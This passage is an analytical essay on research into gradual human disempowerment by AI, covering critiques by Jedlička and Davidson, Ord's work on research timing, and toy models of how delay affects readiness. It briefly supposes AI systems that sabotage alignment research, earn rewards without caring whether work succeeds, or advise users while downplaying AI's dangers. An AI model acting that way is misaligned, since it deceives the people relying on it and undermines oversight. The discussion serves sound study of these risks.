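Some of the classifications are also unsettled. Chin's main discussion says the risk may come from AI that works well or AI that fails, but the summary table lists only AI that works well. Chin classifies the harm as "internalized", meaning it falls mostly on those directly involved, which is an odd label for harm that could affect every citizen. Chin acknowledges that the categories are subjective, that the pathway covers one scenario, and that the model contains no probabilities. The model therefore makes no testable predictions, but it is a real improvement on a general warning about incentives.

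### Would people put up with it?

In 2026, researchers kept adding to the account of how gradual disempowerment could happen. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes short-sighted policy as one way. In August, Jedlička made a broader criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), arguing that the whole literature underestimates how people would respond. Jedlička criticises both Kulveit's paper and a related scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which manipulation, surveillance, security threats, economic disruption and violations of rights accumulate until society collapses.

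Jedlička mainly objects that both accounts contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, AI weakens institutions, and weak institutions let AI spread further. He thinks a serious scenario also needs feedback in the other direction. People who lose their jobs may strike, vote for restrictions or sabotage the technology, and governments may respond. He mentions the Luddites, who destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the rural workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising than the Luddites.

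Jedlička also doubts that the same process would happen everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over its companies and public debate. A "global and permanent" loss of influence would have to overcome all these systems. Even the expectation of superhuman AI might cause enough unrest to change how people develop it, a break he calls a "social singularity".

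He is right that the founding paper says too little about conflict, but his examples are weaker evidence that resistance would work. As he admits, the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect. Strikes also work only while employers need the strikers, and the founding paper suggests that security forces equipped with AI could hold off a revolution. The historical cases are therefore most useful for the early years, while institutions still depend on people and an organised public could change the outcome.

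Jedlička could have turned this into a clear prediction, for example that adoption will slow in industries with strong unions. Instead, he presents his work as a way to widen the range of scenarios and says it isn't a complete predictive model. He allows that the gradual scenario might continue for a long time before an uprising interrupts it, and that a failed uprising might strengthen those in power. Almost nothing that could happen over the next decade would contradict all of this. He also doesn't answer Davidson's question about whether the mechanism needs misaligned AI, because he is asking whether people would resist.

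### Putting a number on influence

Several papers from 2026 show that the field is still far from an agreed definition of what people would lose. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) repeats three research priorities from the founding paper by Kulveit and his co-authors: distinguishing helpful uses of AI from those that displace human influence, finding the thresholds beyond which that influence is critically weakened, and measuring how well remedies work. Almost a year and a half after the founding paper, the newer one still calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even within military AI alone.

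Researchers have made more progress on smaller versions of the problem. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers a single user who gradually stops second-guessing an AI adviser, so a safety check at launch can miss how much influence the adviser later gains. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with AI, but distinguishes it from the more permanent and structural kind that Kulveit describes. Neither result can be applied directly to a country, because a minister who trusts an AI adviser too much might lose the next election to a rival who doesn't.

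In October, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offered H as a shorthand for human agency in general, on a scale from 0 (people have no meaningful agency) to 1 (they have strong, effective influence). Permanent disempowerment requires both a low H and the permanent loss of every realistic means of regaining influence. Separating these conditions helps because a society could have little influence over its institutions for a decade and still recover.

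But the number doesn't show who has the influence. Suppose H is the average of everyone's influence in each of two imaginary countries. In the first, half the citizens have full influence and half have none, so there is a ruling class. In the second, every citizen's influence has fallen by half, and institutions respond weakly to everybody. H is 0.5 in both countries, so it can't distinguish the two outcomes that Davidson wants to keep apart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that its shorthand doesn't specify how influence is distributed, and that any assessment involves value judgements about which kinds of influence matter.

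Choosing a baseline is just as difficult. A participant in another forum discussion tried defining control as whether something would happen if a majority of citizens wanted it. But if most people in a democracy wanted a company to shut down a data centre, courts and property law might well stop them, and even a large majority couldn't get its way quickly. By that standard, people had already lost control before modern AI, so a critic could fairly ask what AI has changed. A good measure would have to detect a loss of influence without counting every constitutional protection as one. Duvenaud has mentioned plans for a Gradual Disempowerment Index, but describes the research as in its "beta" stage.

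### Is the dispute getting narrower?

The field hasn't fully met any of the four tests. It has come closest on the mechanism, where researchers now have several explicit accounts instead of one loose one. They disagree about which is right and sometimes use the same name for all of them. Davidson's concentrated power, Kasirzadeh's accumulating shocks and Kulveit's drifting institutions would need different evidence and probably different remedies.

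The research has begun to produce predictions. A critic of the founding paper listed three features of today's world that should make complete disempowerment unlikely as long as they last. A co-author replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of the three fully failed, but expected the one about AI rights to fail first. That expectation would be wrong if people lost their influence before AI systems had any rights, but it needs a date and a definition of "rights" before anyone could score it. The critic still found the story incomplete and asked for a scenario, even a caricature, in which each step is plausible and power ends up with AI systems instead of shareholders or dictators.

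Another promising disagreement is about the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building AI that does what people want. A sceptic in a related exchange thought that paying it once would achieve much of what companies needed, and that the other side was assuming they would have to pay it for ever. Companies could in principle measure this by comparing the cost and performance of safer and less safe systems over several generations. A shrinking gap would weaken the argument that competition forces everyone to use misaligned AI, while a persistent gap would strengthen it without establishing that people lose their influence as a result.

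*The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (Greenblatt, 2025) suggests making AI developers give outside companies deep access to their models, so that customers could choose who adapts an AI to their interests. A regulator could check whether developers complied and whether customers had a real choice. These checks wouldn't show whether citizens had kept more influence over their government, because nobody has settled how to measure that.

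Criticism has narrowed the dispute where critics and authors answered each other directly. Davidson and Kulveit began with a vague disagreement about whether the threat requires misaligned AI. They ended with a definition of "aligned" under which they still disagree, and a specific question about whether leaders with loyal AI would keep their power. Jedlička raises a good new objection, but it widens the debate without settling any of it. The later calls for a formal definition mostly repeat what Douglas asked for in May 2025. A few days of forum comments did more to identify what people disagreed about than most of the papers that followed, which suggests that the field is slow partly because researchers don't answer one another.

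## What does slow maturation cost?

A sound theory of structural risk could arrive after the people who needed it have lost the power to use it. The best starting point for judging that danger is Toby Ord's essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). It asks whether an hour of work on existential risks, the broader class of threats that could destroy humanity or its long-term potential, is worth more now or decades later.

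### What to do early and what to leave

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take or what would help against it. He imagines someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI wasn't the main danger, that the main danger came from a different part of AI, that regulation would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. She could have avoided much of that bad luck by waiting. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

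He also gives four reasons for starting early. One is course setting, which means checking whether current efforts are headed in the right direction and redirecting them if they aren't. An early correction improves all the work that follows. Another is self-improvement, meaning any lasting gain in ability that takes little to maintain, such as a degree or a better-run organisation. People who make these gains early can use them for longer.

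Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, for instance by investing money or by recruiting people who then recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also warned that growing too fast may change a movement's core values or cause it to collapse.

Ord's last reason for starting early is serial depth. Deep research can have stages that must each wait for the one before, just as builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth is up. Adding people doesn't shorten such work in proportion to their number. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about anything else in the essay. He thought it would be silly to save all the research for the final year, but the examples he knew from business had lead times of a couple of years at most. He couldn't say how the benefit of an early start compared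 with the risk of working on the wrong problem.

Ord advised doing more course setting, self-improvement and growth over the next decade and leaving more of the research on specific risks for the decades after that. This advice depended on having decades before most of the risk from AI, and he estimated about 25 to 35 years based on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among a group of leading AI researchers.

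Ord's preparatory decade ended in 2024, a few months before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Very few people worked on structural risk for most of that decade, so the field needs course setting now, when researchers would already be turning to specific problems under Ord's original schedule.

In January 2026 Toby Tremlett, who selects posts for the Effective Altruism Forum to feature, brought the essay back after almost 12 years. He polled readers on whether the community should have put more of the past decade's resources into growth and less into research. One commenter thought the community still lacked the talent and power that big problems demand. Another said her answer rested largely on her view that people with short AI timelines dominate the discussion too much. Three written replies can't establish whether Ord's advice was right, though hers shows how much the answer depends on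 timelines.

### The same reasoning with a few years left

Ord now expects less time. In an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July, he put his median for transformative AI at 2038, about 12 years away. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it wanted to and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. The AI Futures Project forecasts much shorter timelines, so his considerations are worth revisiting for a horizon of three to six years.

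Short timelines most reduce the value of growing the field. Suppose an hour spent recruiting grows in value by 25% a year. After 21 years it is worth more than 100 hours of work, but after three years it is worth only about two. Short timelines also reduce the value of self-improvement. A doctorate that takes four or five years is a good choice for someone with 30 years to use it and a poor one for someone with five, at least if the only aim is to affect how transformative AI arrives.

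Course setting keeps more of its value under short timelines. There is less later work to redirect, but the correction can take little effort. Davidson and Kulveit found out in a short exchange of comments that they were using "aligned" differently, and anyone designing a remedy could use that distinction the next day.

Structural risk is hard to see partly because it is far away and partly because its researchers lack agreed concepts, so it should become only somewhat easier to see as it gets closer. An economist can watch a company replace its clerks this year and still not know whether she is looking at gradual disempowerment or ordinary automation.

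Ord's guess of "less than a tenth" therefore only partly applies here. Researchers could still be working on the wrong mechanism, but with so few people in the field, it is less likely that someone else would have done the work anyway. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord says AI safety and governance are probably more neglected now than they will be later, which raises the value of direct work today.

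If timelines are short, waiting ten years to do research may be no better than doing it now, even if early research is worth only a tenth as much as later research. Suppose that early research is certain to be in time, that the later research keeps its full value only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, and that the chance of arrival is the same every year until it happens. If the median arrival time is 30 years away, the later research has a 79% chance of being in time, so waiting is clearly better. If the median is three years away, the chance is about 10%, and the two options are roughly equal.

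When timelines are short, the consideration Ord trusted least becomes the most important one. A two-year lead time hardly matters to someone with 30 years, who can start almost whenever she likes, but it takes up most of the time of someone with three.

### Where structural risk research fits

Defining the problem is course setting because it changes what everyone else in the field should work on. This includes settling whether gradual disempowerment needs misaligned AI, whether it ends with a few people in power or nobody in power, and what would count as success.

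Detailed remedies are the work most open to nearsightedness. For example, a lawyer could spend two years drafting rules for Greenblatt's proposal to give outside companies deep access to AI developers' models, defining access and setting penalties for refusing it. If the main danger turned out to be a small group of officials with AI loyal to them, many of those rules would be irrelevant.

Some work falls between these. A historical database of how states treated citizens whose labour they didn't need would be useful under several accounts of the mechanism, as would people who understand both public finance and machine learning. Ord thinks nearsightedness is less of a problem for general-purpose resources of this sort, such as money, advocates and political influence, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter.

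The field could still do some concrete research before it has a finished definition. Ord allows for some early research on specifics if it shows whether a risk is credible, earns academic respect, or gives supporters something to rally around. He thinks a movement would be extremely hard to maintain if its work stayed too abstract for too long. A commenter in 2014 went further and argued that concrete research teaches people things they would never learn from theory. For structural risk, trying to write one remedy in full may quickly show that the definition behind it is too vague, which would make the draft useful even if nobody enacted it.

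### Why more people may not be enough

More money might not speed up the slow parts of the work. The alignment researcher Nate Soares explains why in *A note about differential technological development*. He supposes that making an advanced AI system safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Teams can do 900 of those in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people join. If the AI is 26 years away and something brings it forward by two years, the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time, and the project fails even if researchers finish all 900 of the other person-years in exchange.

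Soares made up the numbers, and he was mainly criticizing research that speeds up AI while being presented as safety work. He expects some research to include long stretches that must be done in sequence, because he thinks technical fields often grow up around subtly wrong concepts. A new generation then learns the subject well enough to see the flaw while still young enough to look for another approach. If a field has to go through that cycle three times, five years won't be enough, however many people it hires.

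One of commenters' two good objections was that engineers work in parallel very well, as the speed of technological progress in wartime suggests. Someone replied that a large workforce helps once somebody knows how the work could be done even in principle, and that alignment hadn't reached that stage. Structural risk research hasn't either. For example, thirty statistical offices could collect data at the same time, but only after somebody had told them what to count.

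The other objection was that favouring serial work assumes people already know which questions researchers should work on. Sometimes they learn this from work that many people can do at once. For example, researchers could do a dozen case studies of automated ministries at the same time, and the results might show that theorists had been working on the wrong question.

Trammell (2026), an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, gives a more general account in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. He points out that a second copy of a research paper adds nothing to the first, so more researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. In his example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers it brings in, because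 they have to find, make and test improvements, probably several times over.

Better tools can raise Trammell's limit on the number of useful researchers. The factory's engineers could test many changes at once if they had an accurate simulator of the production line. For structural risk, an agreed definition of lost influence would similarly let historians, economists and modellers work separately and still produce results that fit together. A definition is therefore more urgent than its place on a list of research projects suggests, because without one, extra staff will mostly produce more papers whose results can't be combined.

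Finding the right concept is only part of the delay. In *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, Steven Byrnes argues that even after the research succeeds, counterintuitive ideas can take years more to win broad agreement. People have to refine the arguments, gather evidence and write teaching materials. Hiring fast doesn't help much, because newcomers know less and someone has to train them.

Politics adds steps that researchers can't control. In his interview with Wiblin, Ord describes how the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers but needed proof that the other side was doing it too. Eventually somebody suggested sawing the aircraft in half and leaving the pieces where the rival's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people have such ideas only after considering a problem for a long time. Even then, the idea was of no use until both governments accepted destroying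 weapons they had already built.

Some of the delay in structural risk research looks avoidable. Conceptual work takes time both to think and to wait for replies, and critics and authors seldom answer each other. A funder could probably shorten the wait without adding many people by paying authors and critics to respond to each other within a month.

### What one year is worth

A simple model roughly illustrates how much is lost through a delay. It is not a forecast, and it isn't Ord's. Let *D* be the number of years until researchers have reached useful results and institutions have adopted them, and let *m* be the number of years until the median date for transformative AI.

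The model assumes that, for as long as transformative AI hasn't arrived, the chance that it arrives in the next year stays the same. It also assumes that results have their full value if institutions adopt them before that date and no value afterwards. There is then a one-half chance that AI hasn't arrived after *m* years, a one-quarter chance after 2*m* years, and so on. The chance that the research is in time is

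P = 2^(−D/m)

| Median arrival | Chance of arrival each year | In time if D = 6 | In time if D = 5 | Gain from saving one year | In time if D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 21% | 25% | 31% | 6.5 points | 10% |
| 6 years | 11% | 50% | 56% | 6.1 points | 31% |
| 12 years | 6% | 71% | 75% | 4.2 points | 56% |
| 24 years | 3% | 84% | 87% | 2.5 points | 75% |

Nobody knows the true value of *D*, and six years may be optimistic. Ord allows about five years for a book to have real impact, including the time to plan, write and publish it and at least a year for people to absorb it. He also recalls not knowing what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance" when they met ten years ago. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Research on the ozone layer took 13 years to go from a hypothesis to a treaty. General studies of research delays don't help much in estimating *D*. *The Answer Is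 17 Years, What Is the Question* (2011) reviewed 23 papers on the subject and found few that were comparable, because they measured different things at different points.

Saving a year helps most when it is uncertain whether the research will be finished before transformative AI arrives. If the research would otherwise take six years, saving one raises the chance of finishing in time by at most 6.7 percentage points, which happens when the median arrival date is about 3.8 years away. (For very small savings, such as a week, the peak is at *D* ln 2, or about 4.2 years.) The gain falls to 1.6 points with a median of one year, because the research will almost certainly be late anyway, and to 0.7 points with a median of 100 years, because it will almost certainly be in time. Short timelines are therefore a reason to hurry only up to a point, and someone who expects transformative AI next year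 has little reason to speed up a six-year project.

In the model, slowing AI down by a year has the same effect as finishing the research a year sooner, provided that every possible arrival date moves back by a year and the researchers keep working. A slowdown would also give everyone working on other AI risks an extra year. But for structural research, *m* should be the median date for lock-in or for the loss of citizens' bargaining power. A pause in training might hardly delay either.

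The constant yearly chance is unrealistic too. It makes the coming year the most likely one for transformative AI to arrive, while most forecasters expect the probability to peak somewhat later and then decline slowly. In March 2026 Ord described a forecast by Kokotajlo with a median of 2030 and a 37% chance that the AI in question would arrive after January 2033. A constant yearly chance with the same median would give about 31%. Kokotajlo has since shortened his timelines, but the comparison suggests that the model only slightly understates the chance that slow research will mature in time.

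The all-or-nothing assumption matters more. Suppose researchers could produce a usable definition in two years and the full set of indicators and remedies in six. With a median timeline of three years, the definition would have a 63% chance of being ready in time, and the full set only 25%. Researchers with short timelines should therefore divide the work into parts that are useful on their own, rather than save everything for a complete theory.

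### Costs that don't show up in the dates

A slow field can also miss political opportunities. The legislative proposals of late 2026 are mainly about how companies develop AI. Anyone who wanted to add a clause protecting citizens' bargaining power would have to tell a regulator what to measure, and researchers can't yet specify that.

There may be other chances. Ord suggests that by 2035 unemployment could be in double figures and public feeling about AI very strong, which would change what politicians are willing to consider. People worried about their jobs might be more interested in structural risk than the public is today, but they might also have less power to get what they want. Ord also warns that people who wait for certainty will be left with only "knee-jerk" responses.

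Talented researchers may leave structural risk, or never join. A graduate student choosing between it and a technical safety field with established benchmarks can see how she would get a result in the technical field. In structural risk she might spend a year arguing about definitions, and a hiring committee might not know how to judge her work. The commenter who wanted more concrete work in 2014 thought that a movement that only talks about doing research attracts people who like to talk about research. Losing the people who could clarify the field keeps it unclear for longer, which drives more of them away.

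Outsiders can also settle the agenda before the field does, because officials who need a definition will take whatever is available. If a ministry adopted Chin's pathway from job loss to poverty as its definition, it could pay everyone a basic income and consider the problem solved, even though people would still depend on a government that didn't need them. Researchers who arrived five years later with a better definition would have to argue with a department that had built its budget and staff around the old one.

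### The cost of settling too early

All these costs are reasons to hurry, but a field that hurries can settle on the wrong paradigm. Researchers doing normal science within that paradigm get efficient at solving the wrong puzzles, and fewer of them have a reason to notice that it is wrong.

The same toy model can be extended to estimate how much accuracy is worth giving up to finish sooner. Suppose a definition has no value if it is wrong, and researchers who take six years have a 60% chance of getting it right. If the median time until AI arrives is three years, finishing a year sooner is worthwhile as long as that chance stays above about 48%. The threshold rises to about 53% with a median of six years and 58% with a median of 24 years. In general, the proportion of accuracy worth giving up to save a year equals the chance that AI arrives in any given year. People with short timelines should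 therefore accept noticeably rougher concepts than people with long ones.

That probably favours haste too much, because a wrong definition can do harm. A well-meaning government that understood gradual disempowerment only as a problem of competition could build the single nationalised AI laboratory that Douglas thinks might make a coup more likely. Accounting for this kind of harm raises the 48% figure.

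The danger also depends on how hard a definition is to replace. Researchers can easily abandon a working definition in a paper, but an official index is much harder to change because governments and journalists want figures they can compare from year to year. If statisticians built an index now on an average such as H, governments could be stuck for years with a figure that doesn't show who holds the influence. The field can agree quickly on terms for its own use, but it should be slower to put them into an index or a law.

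## Can the work wait until the problem is clearer?

Researchers could avoid settling on the wrong definition by waiting. Davidson argues in his notes on the founding paper on gradual disempowerment that, if the problem is real, researchers will be able to watch it happen and may then quickly learn what they can only guess at now.

### The case for postponing

Coups and AI takeovers leave little time to respond. By the time either is obvious, the people or systems behind it may be strong enough to defeat any resistance, so preparation has to happen beforehand. Gradual disempowerment would instead unfold over years, and researchers would understand it much better once it had started. Unless AI was severely misaligned, they would also have powerful AI to help them respond. Davidson says these points suggest "punting work on this" until later.

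He adds that if everyone really were losing power, everyone would have an extremely strong incentive to fix the problem. The problem might also shrink by itself. Davidson thinks the threat is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned but isn't trying to seize power, and he doubts that this middle state would last. While institutions slowly changed, companies could have millions of AI systems work on alignment for years, each thinking over 100 times as fast as a person. Systems good enough to help would produce better successors, which would help even more, but systems that sabotaged the work would pose the familiar takeover problem. He allows that the middle state might persist if AI systems learned to earn their rewards without caring whether the research succeeded.

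Postponing looks even better when researchers are scarce. Mowshowitz notes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that faster disasters could come first. Someone who helps prevent a takeover therefore also gives later researchers a chance to study gradual disempowerment. Early remedies might even do harm. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to well-aligned AI, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. If a government relied on today's theory to require human approval everywhere, it might block something better.

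Structural risk research probably takes less away from other safety work than it seems to, though. Duvenaud points out that the two kinds of work may need somewhat different skills. A historian who studies how states treat citizens they don't need can't easily switch to testing AI systems for deception. Money is easier to move, so the argument applies more to funders than to most potential researchers.

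### Would foresight be enough?

Davidson co-founded Forethought, a research group that launched publicly in March 2025. The group thought AI research would most likely become largely automated within two to eight years. On the day of the launch, two of its researchers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could pack a century of technological progress into a decade.

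A reader asked under the launch post whether Forethought would work on plans to avoid gradual disempowerment. A staff member replied that it would, but that opinions within the team varied. "Fin and Tom", presumably Moorhouse and Davidson, were pretty worried about the scenario. The staff member was less convinced that the work was worthwhile, and expected people to foresee the bad versions and stop them, especially with advanced AI to help. They also thought that the likelier versions might be "alien" rather than bad, and that steering history away from a really bad outcome seemed particularly hard.

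Someone replied that many people were not seeing the problem coming. AI safety researchers, for instance, had been too optimistic that companies would put safety ahead of competitiveness. The respondent added that foresight wouldn't be enough, because these are collective action problems, and compared the staff member's reasoning to the fallacy that if a problem is real, other people will deal with it. The respondent granted that the problem might be hard to solve now, but suggested that a lot of work could make it solvable.

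The charge of fallacy is a little unfair, since predicting that people will act when they see a danger is different from assuming that someone is already working on it. But people who see a danger still need to know what to do, and not many are working that out. MacAskill guesses that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing extreme concentrations of human power, the version of the problem that Davidson finds more plausible. When MacAskill asked people at a summit to rank causes, concentration of power came first and the governance of a world with AGI tied for third. Only 16 people answered, and he warns that they were probably not representative.

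The staff member's doubt about steering history is also a poor reason to wait. Postponing makes sense only if the problem will get easier, but if the outcome is hard to change now, it will probably be harder once companies and governments have reorganised themselves around AI. People should drop the problem if they think it is hopeless and start early if they think it is hard but solvable.

For that to happen, people must be able to see the signs and still have the power to act on them, and those who profit from the drift must not be able to stop them. For AI to make the difference Davidson expects, people must also ask for good advice and follow it.

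### Seeing the signs

Some questions will get clearer with time. Nobody can deduce today whether voters will prefer AI that flatters them, or whether shareholders will keep control of companies that AI runs. A few years of experience could settle questions like these, which theorists might otherwise argue about for decades.

But people may see what is happening and not consider it a problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe people voluntarily handing influence to AI systems step by step, because the systems are more competent. Any one step may be legal, useful and popular. If a tax office uses AI to answer letters in an hour instead of a month, few people will complain about human disempowerment. In a comment mainly about whether misaligned AI would kill everyone, MacAskill said that in most scenarios of human disempowerment, people in general "feel pretty fine with it". If he is right, public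 alarm is a poor signal for researchers to wait for.

Davidson imagines how people might explain the signs away in a scenario he built to test his own scepticism. Careful scientific studies show that popular AI systems reason badly about the future. Most users ignore the studies, partly because the same systems are reliable wherever anyone can check them. They take warnings as attacks on their status, and some come to believe that what happens in 20 years isn't their concern. Even if he is right that such a change is unlikely, the scenario illustrates that publishing good evidence may not be enough to persuade people.

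Governments face a version of this problem with AI in general. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. If governments act early, they may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

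The dilemma is worse for gradual disempowerment than for many other risks. With cyberattacks, a small incident can warn people before a large one, and everybody agrees that the small one was bad. Gradual disempowerment may produce no such incident. The clearest proof that citizens had lost their bargaining power would be that most of them kept demanding a change and didn't get it, but by then it would be too late to use the evidence. Researchers would have to rely on weaker, earlier signs, and deciding which of those count is part of the conceptual work that Davidson's argument would postpone.

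### Having the power to act

Even people who see exactly what is happening may be unable to stop it. In an interview with Wiblin, Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and could see what was happening, but industry created an enormous new source of wealth in which they mostly had no part. If even aristocrats lost their position, ordinary citizens can't assume they would do better.

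The comparison has limits. The aristocrats lost their lead to other people, over generations, and had no AI advisers. Most of their families stayed comfortable, so they may not have thought the decline worth fighting. But their example counts against the idea that anyone with enough warning and a strong enough incentive will find a way to keep their power.

Citizens now influence society mainly through votes, purchases and work. Kulveit and his co-authors argue that AI can weaken even formal controls such as voting and consumer choice. Davidson's argument needs these controls to keep working until the danger is well understood. They may well keep working, since governments could continue to hold honest elections long after they stopped needing most people's labour. It is less clear whether officials would still feel obliged to do what voters asked.

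One of Davidson's own ideas shows why timing matters. To keep people from depending on the state for their income, a government could tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the yearly returns. Eventually everyone would have an income that didn't depend on new redistribution each year. A government has good reasons to agree to this while it needs its citizens' work and taxes, but once it doesn't, they would have nothing to offer in return. Even if the law passed early, a later government could repeal it, though people with their own wealth would be in a better position to object.

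### Overcoming those who profit

Davidson's point about incentives is weakest here. If everyone were losing power, rulers and company owners would want to fix the problem as much as anyone. But he thinks power is much more likely to become concentrated. In that case, the people best able to stop the process would benefit from it, so we couldn't count on their self-interest to make waiting safe.

A social dilemma can block action even when nobody gains in the end. Davidson considers groups that would each accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe in 20 years in exchange for a 5% rise in their status relative to others. As an illustration, suppose 20 groups of equal standing take this bargain and each adds an independent 1% risk. Their gains in relative status cancel out because all 20 rise together, but the chance of catastrophe is now about 18%. Every group could have predicted this and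 still taken the bargain, because refusing it alone would have meant falling behind. Davidson answers that people who expect long and comfortable lives will be less willing to risk them.

A defender of the founding paper offered a starker example in a forum discussion. Two rival teams each consist of people and AI, and only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. The people in one team ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The people in the other ask for the same thing, but on the condition that they stay in charge. The defender predicted that the first team would survive but its people would no longer be in power. When AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a team that waits hours or weeks for people to hold a real one will lose.

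A critic asked why only one team could survive, which is the right question because the example's result depends on that rule. A cautious company might survive but earn less than its rival, and a regulator could make both follow the same slow procedure. The example fits armies at war much better than it fits supermarkets. Davidson also thinks the leaders of a few countries and companies would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish the others' cheating later.

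AI might help rivals reach agreements too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that each side could send an AI delegate that knows its secrets. The delegates would negotiate, report only the deal, and forget everything else. This could remove one obstacle to cooperation, although both sides would first have to trust the delegates. The defender of the founding paper expects that kind of assurance to keep requiring substantial resources even if alignment is solved, so those who skip the checks would keep an advantage.

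Powerful people sometimes make concessions without being forced to. One commenter observed that the best writers and philosophers in the age of kings were mostly commoners, and that kings and aristocrats who read their work were sometimes sincerely persuaded to give up some power. But the commenter thought the threat of revolution had mattered more. If AI makes institutions less dependent on people, it weakens that threat and leaves people relying more on persuasion, which may not be enough.

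### Asking for advice and following it

The most hopeful part of Davidson's case is that people will have help that no earlier society had. In the same forum discussion, the critic expected leaders to ask AI what would result from different ways of running a government or company. If the AI predicted that people would lose all their power, the leaders would choose something else. They wouldn't need to be generous, because shareholders, board members and officials would want to keep their own power. The critic accepted that this might not work for problems that require coordination.

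Someone on the other side imagined an AI that answers honestly but doesn't help. It confirms that the user is on a path to gradual disempowerment and that avoiding it would take massive government reform. It then explains that it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, since that would be illegal, and offers mental health advice instead. The example is a joke, but a company could easily build such a system by training it to be truthful, obey the law and avoid political trouble.

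People would probably use AI advice a lot. Duvenaud expects that they will hear about AI systems' biases, and sometimes notice them, but still find AI the most trustworthy source available. He compares this to Wikipedia, which he considers biased on many politicised topics but usually the best source for anyone who doesn't know an expert. The details of the bias therefore matter. If an AI adviser were right about medicine and tax but played down the dangers of relying on AI, its accuracy elsewhere would lead people to trust it about those dangers too, which would make the bias harmful.

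MacAskill and Moorhouse are fairly optimistic about the advice itself. They assume that users in an open market will prefer honest and reliable AI, so competition will favour it. They also cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, with effects that lasted a couple of months. This is encouraging, though most people lose less by giving up a conspiracy theory than by giving up a profitable business.

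They are less sure that decision-makers will listen. Procurement rules or worries about data privacy could keep the best systems out of government at critical moments. Leaders might also follow only the advice they already like. Officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, yet they choose advisers largely for personal acquaintance, loyalty and shared ideology. Better AI wouldn't change those habits by itself. Getting officials used to testing and questioning AI advice takes time, so postponing it would be unwise.

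### What can wait, and what can't

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the same question as Davidson about a much wider range of problems. They agree that people should leave some work to future AI. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery dramatically, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand today. They also see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, because both will probably arrive late. They would still like at least a few people to develop expertise in these areas.

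They recommend preparing now for a problem if it will arrive, or the chance to solve it will disappear, before AI can help. They discuss Kulveit's work under the heading of new competitive pressures, which they include among the problems for which that chance may disappear early. Most of their examples concern weapons, outer space and struggles for power, but the same reasons apply to structural risk research.

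Some political steps take years however good the advice is. Treaties need negotiation, politicians serve fixed terms, and people need time to learn enough to make good decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have led to a much riskier course. A parliament redesigning its tax system at that pace would have the same trouble, even if AI wrote an excellent bill overnight.

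Early rules can also last. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect important agreements about outer space by about 2027, and note that the last major one has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. A good early rule on structural risk could protect people through the whole transition, but a bad one could last just as long. Some early measures carry less of this danger because they keep later choices open.

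Other agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it builds superintelligence first. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one has won, it has no reason to make the deal. Similarly, within a country, almost everyone might now support limits on how far a government can become independent of its citizens, because nobody can be sure of belonging to the group that would benefit. People who later know they are in that group will be much less interested.

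The strongest reply to Davidson is probably that each year of waiting makes the politics harder, even though it makes the research easier. He is right that researchers will know more later about how disempowerment works, but by then both they and the people who gain from it will also know more about who gains.

### Gradual and soon

Davidson's argument depends on the process being gradual, which leaves time between the first clear signs and the loss of bargaining power. Short timelines could reduce that time, because AI that speeds up technology may also speed up the replacement of people. Elections, court cases and treaties would not speed up nearly as much.

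A toy calculation with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that at today's pace, 12 years would pass between clear signs of gradual disempowerment and the loss of citizens' bargaining power. Researchers who start only when the signs are clear need three years to work out a response, and governments need three more to adopt it. If researchers have done the groundwork beforehand, only the three years for adoption remain. Suppose also that faster technology shortens the 12 years in proportion but does not speed up research or politics.

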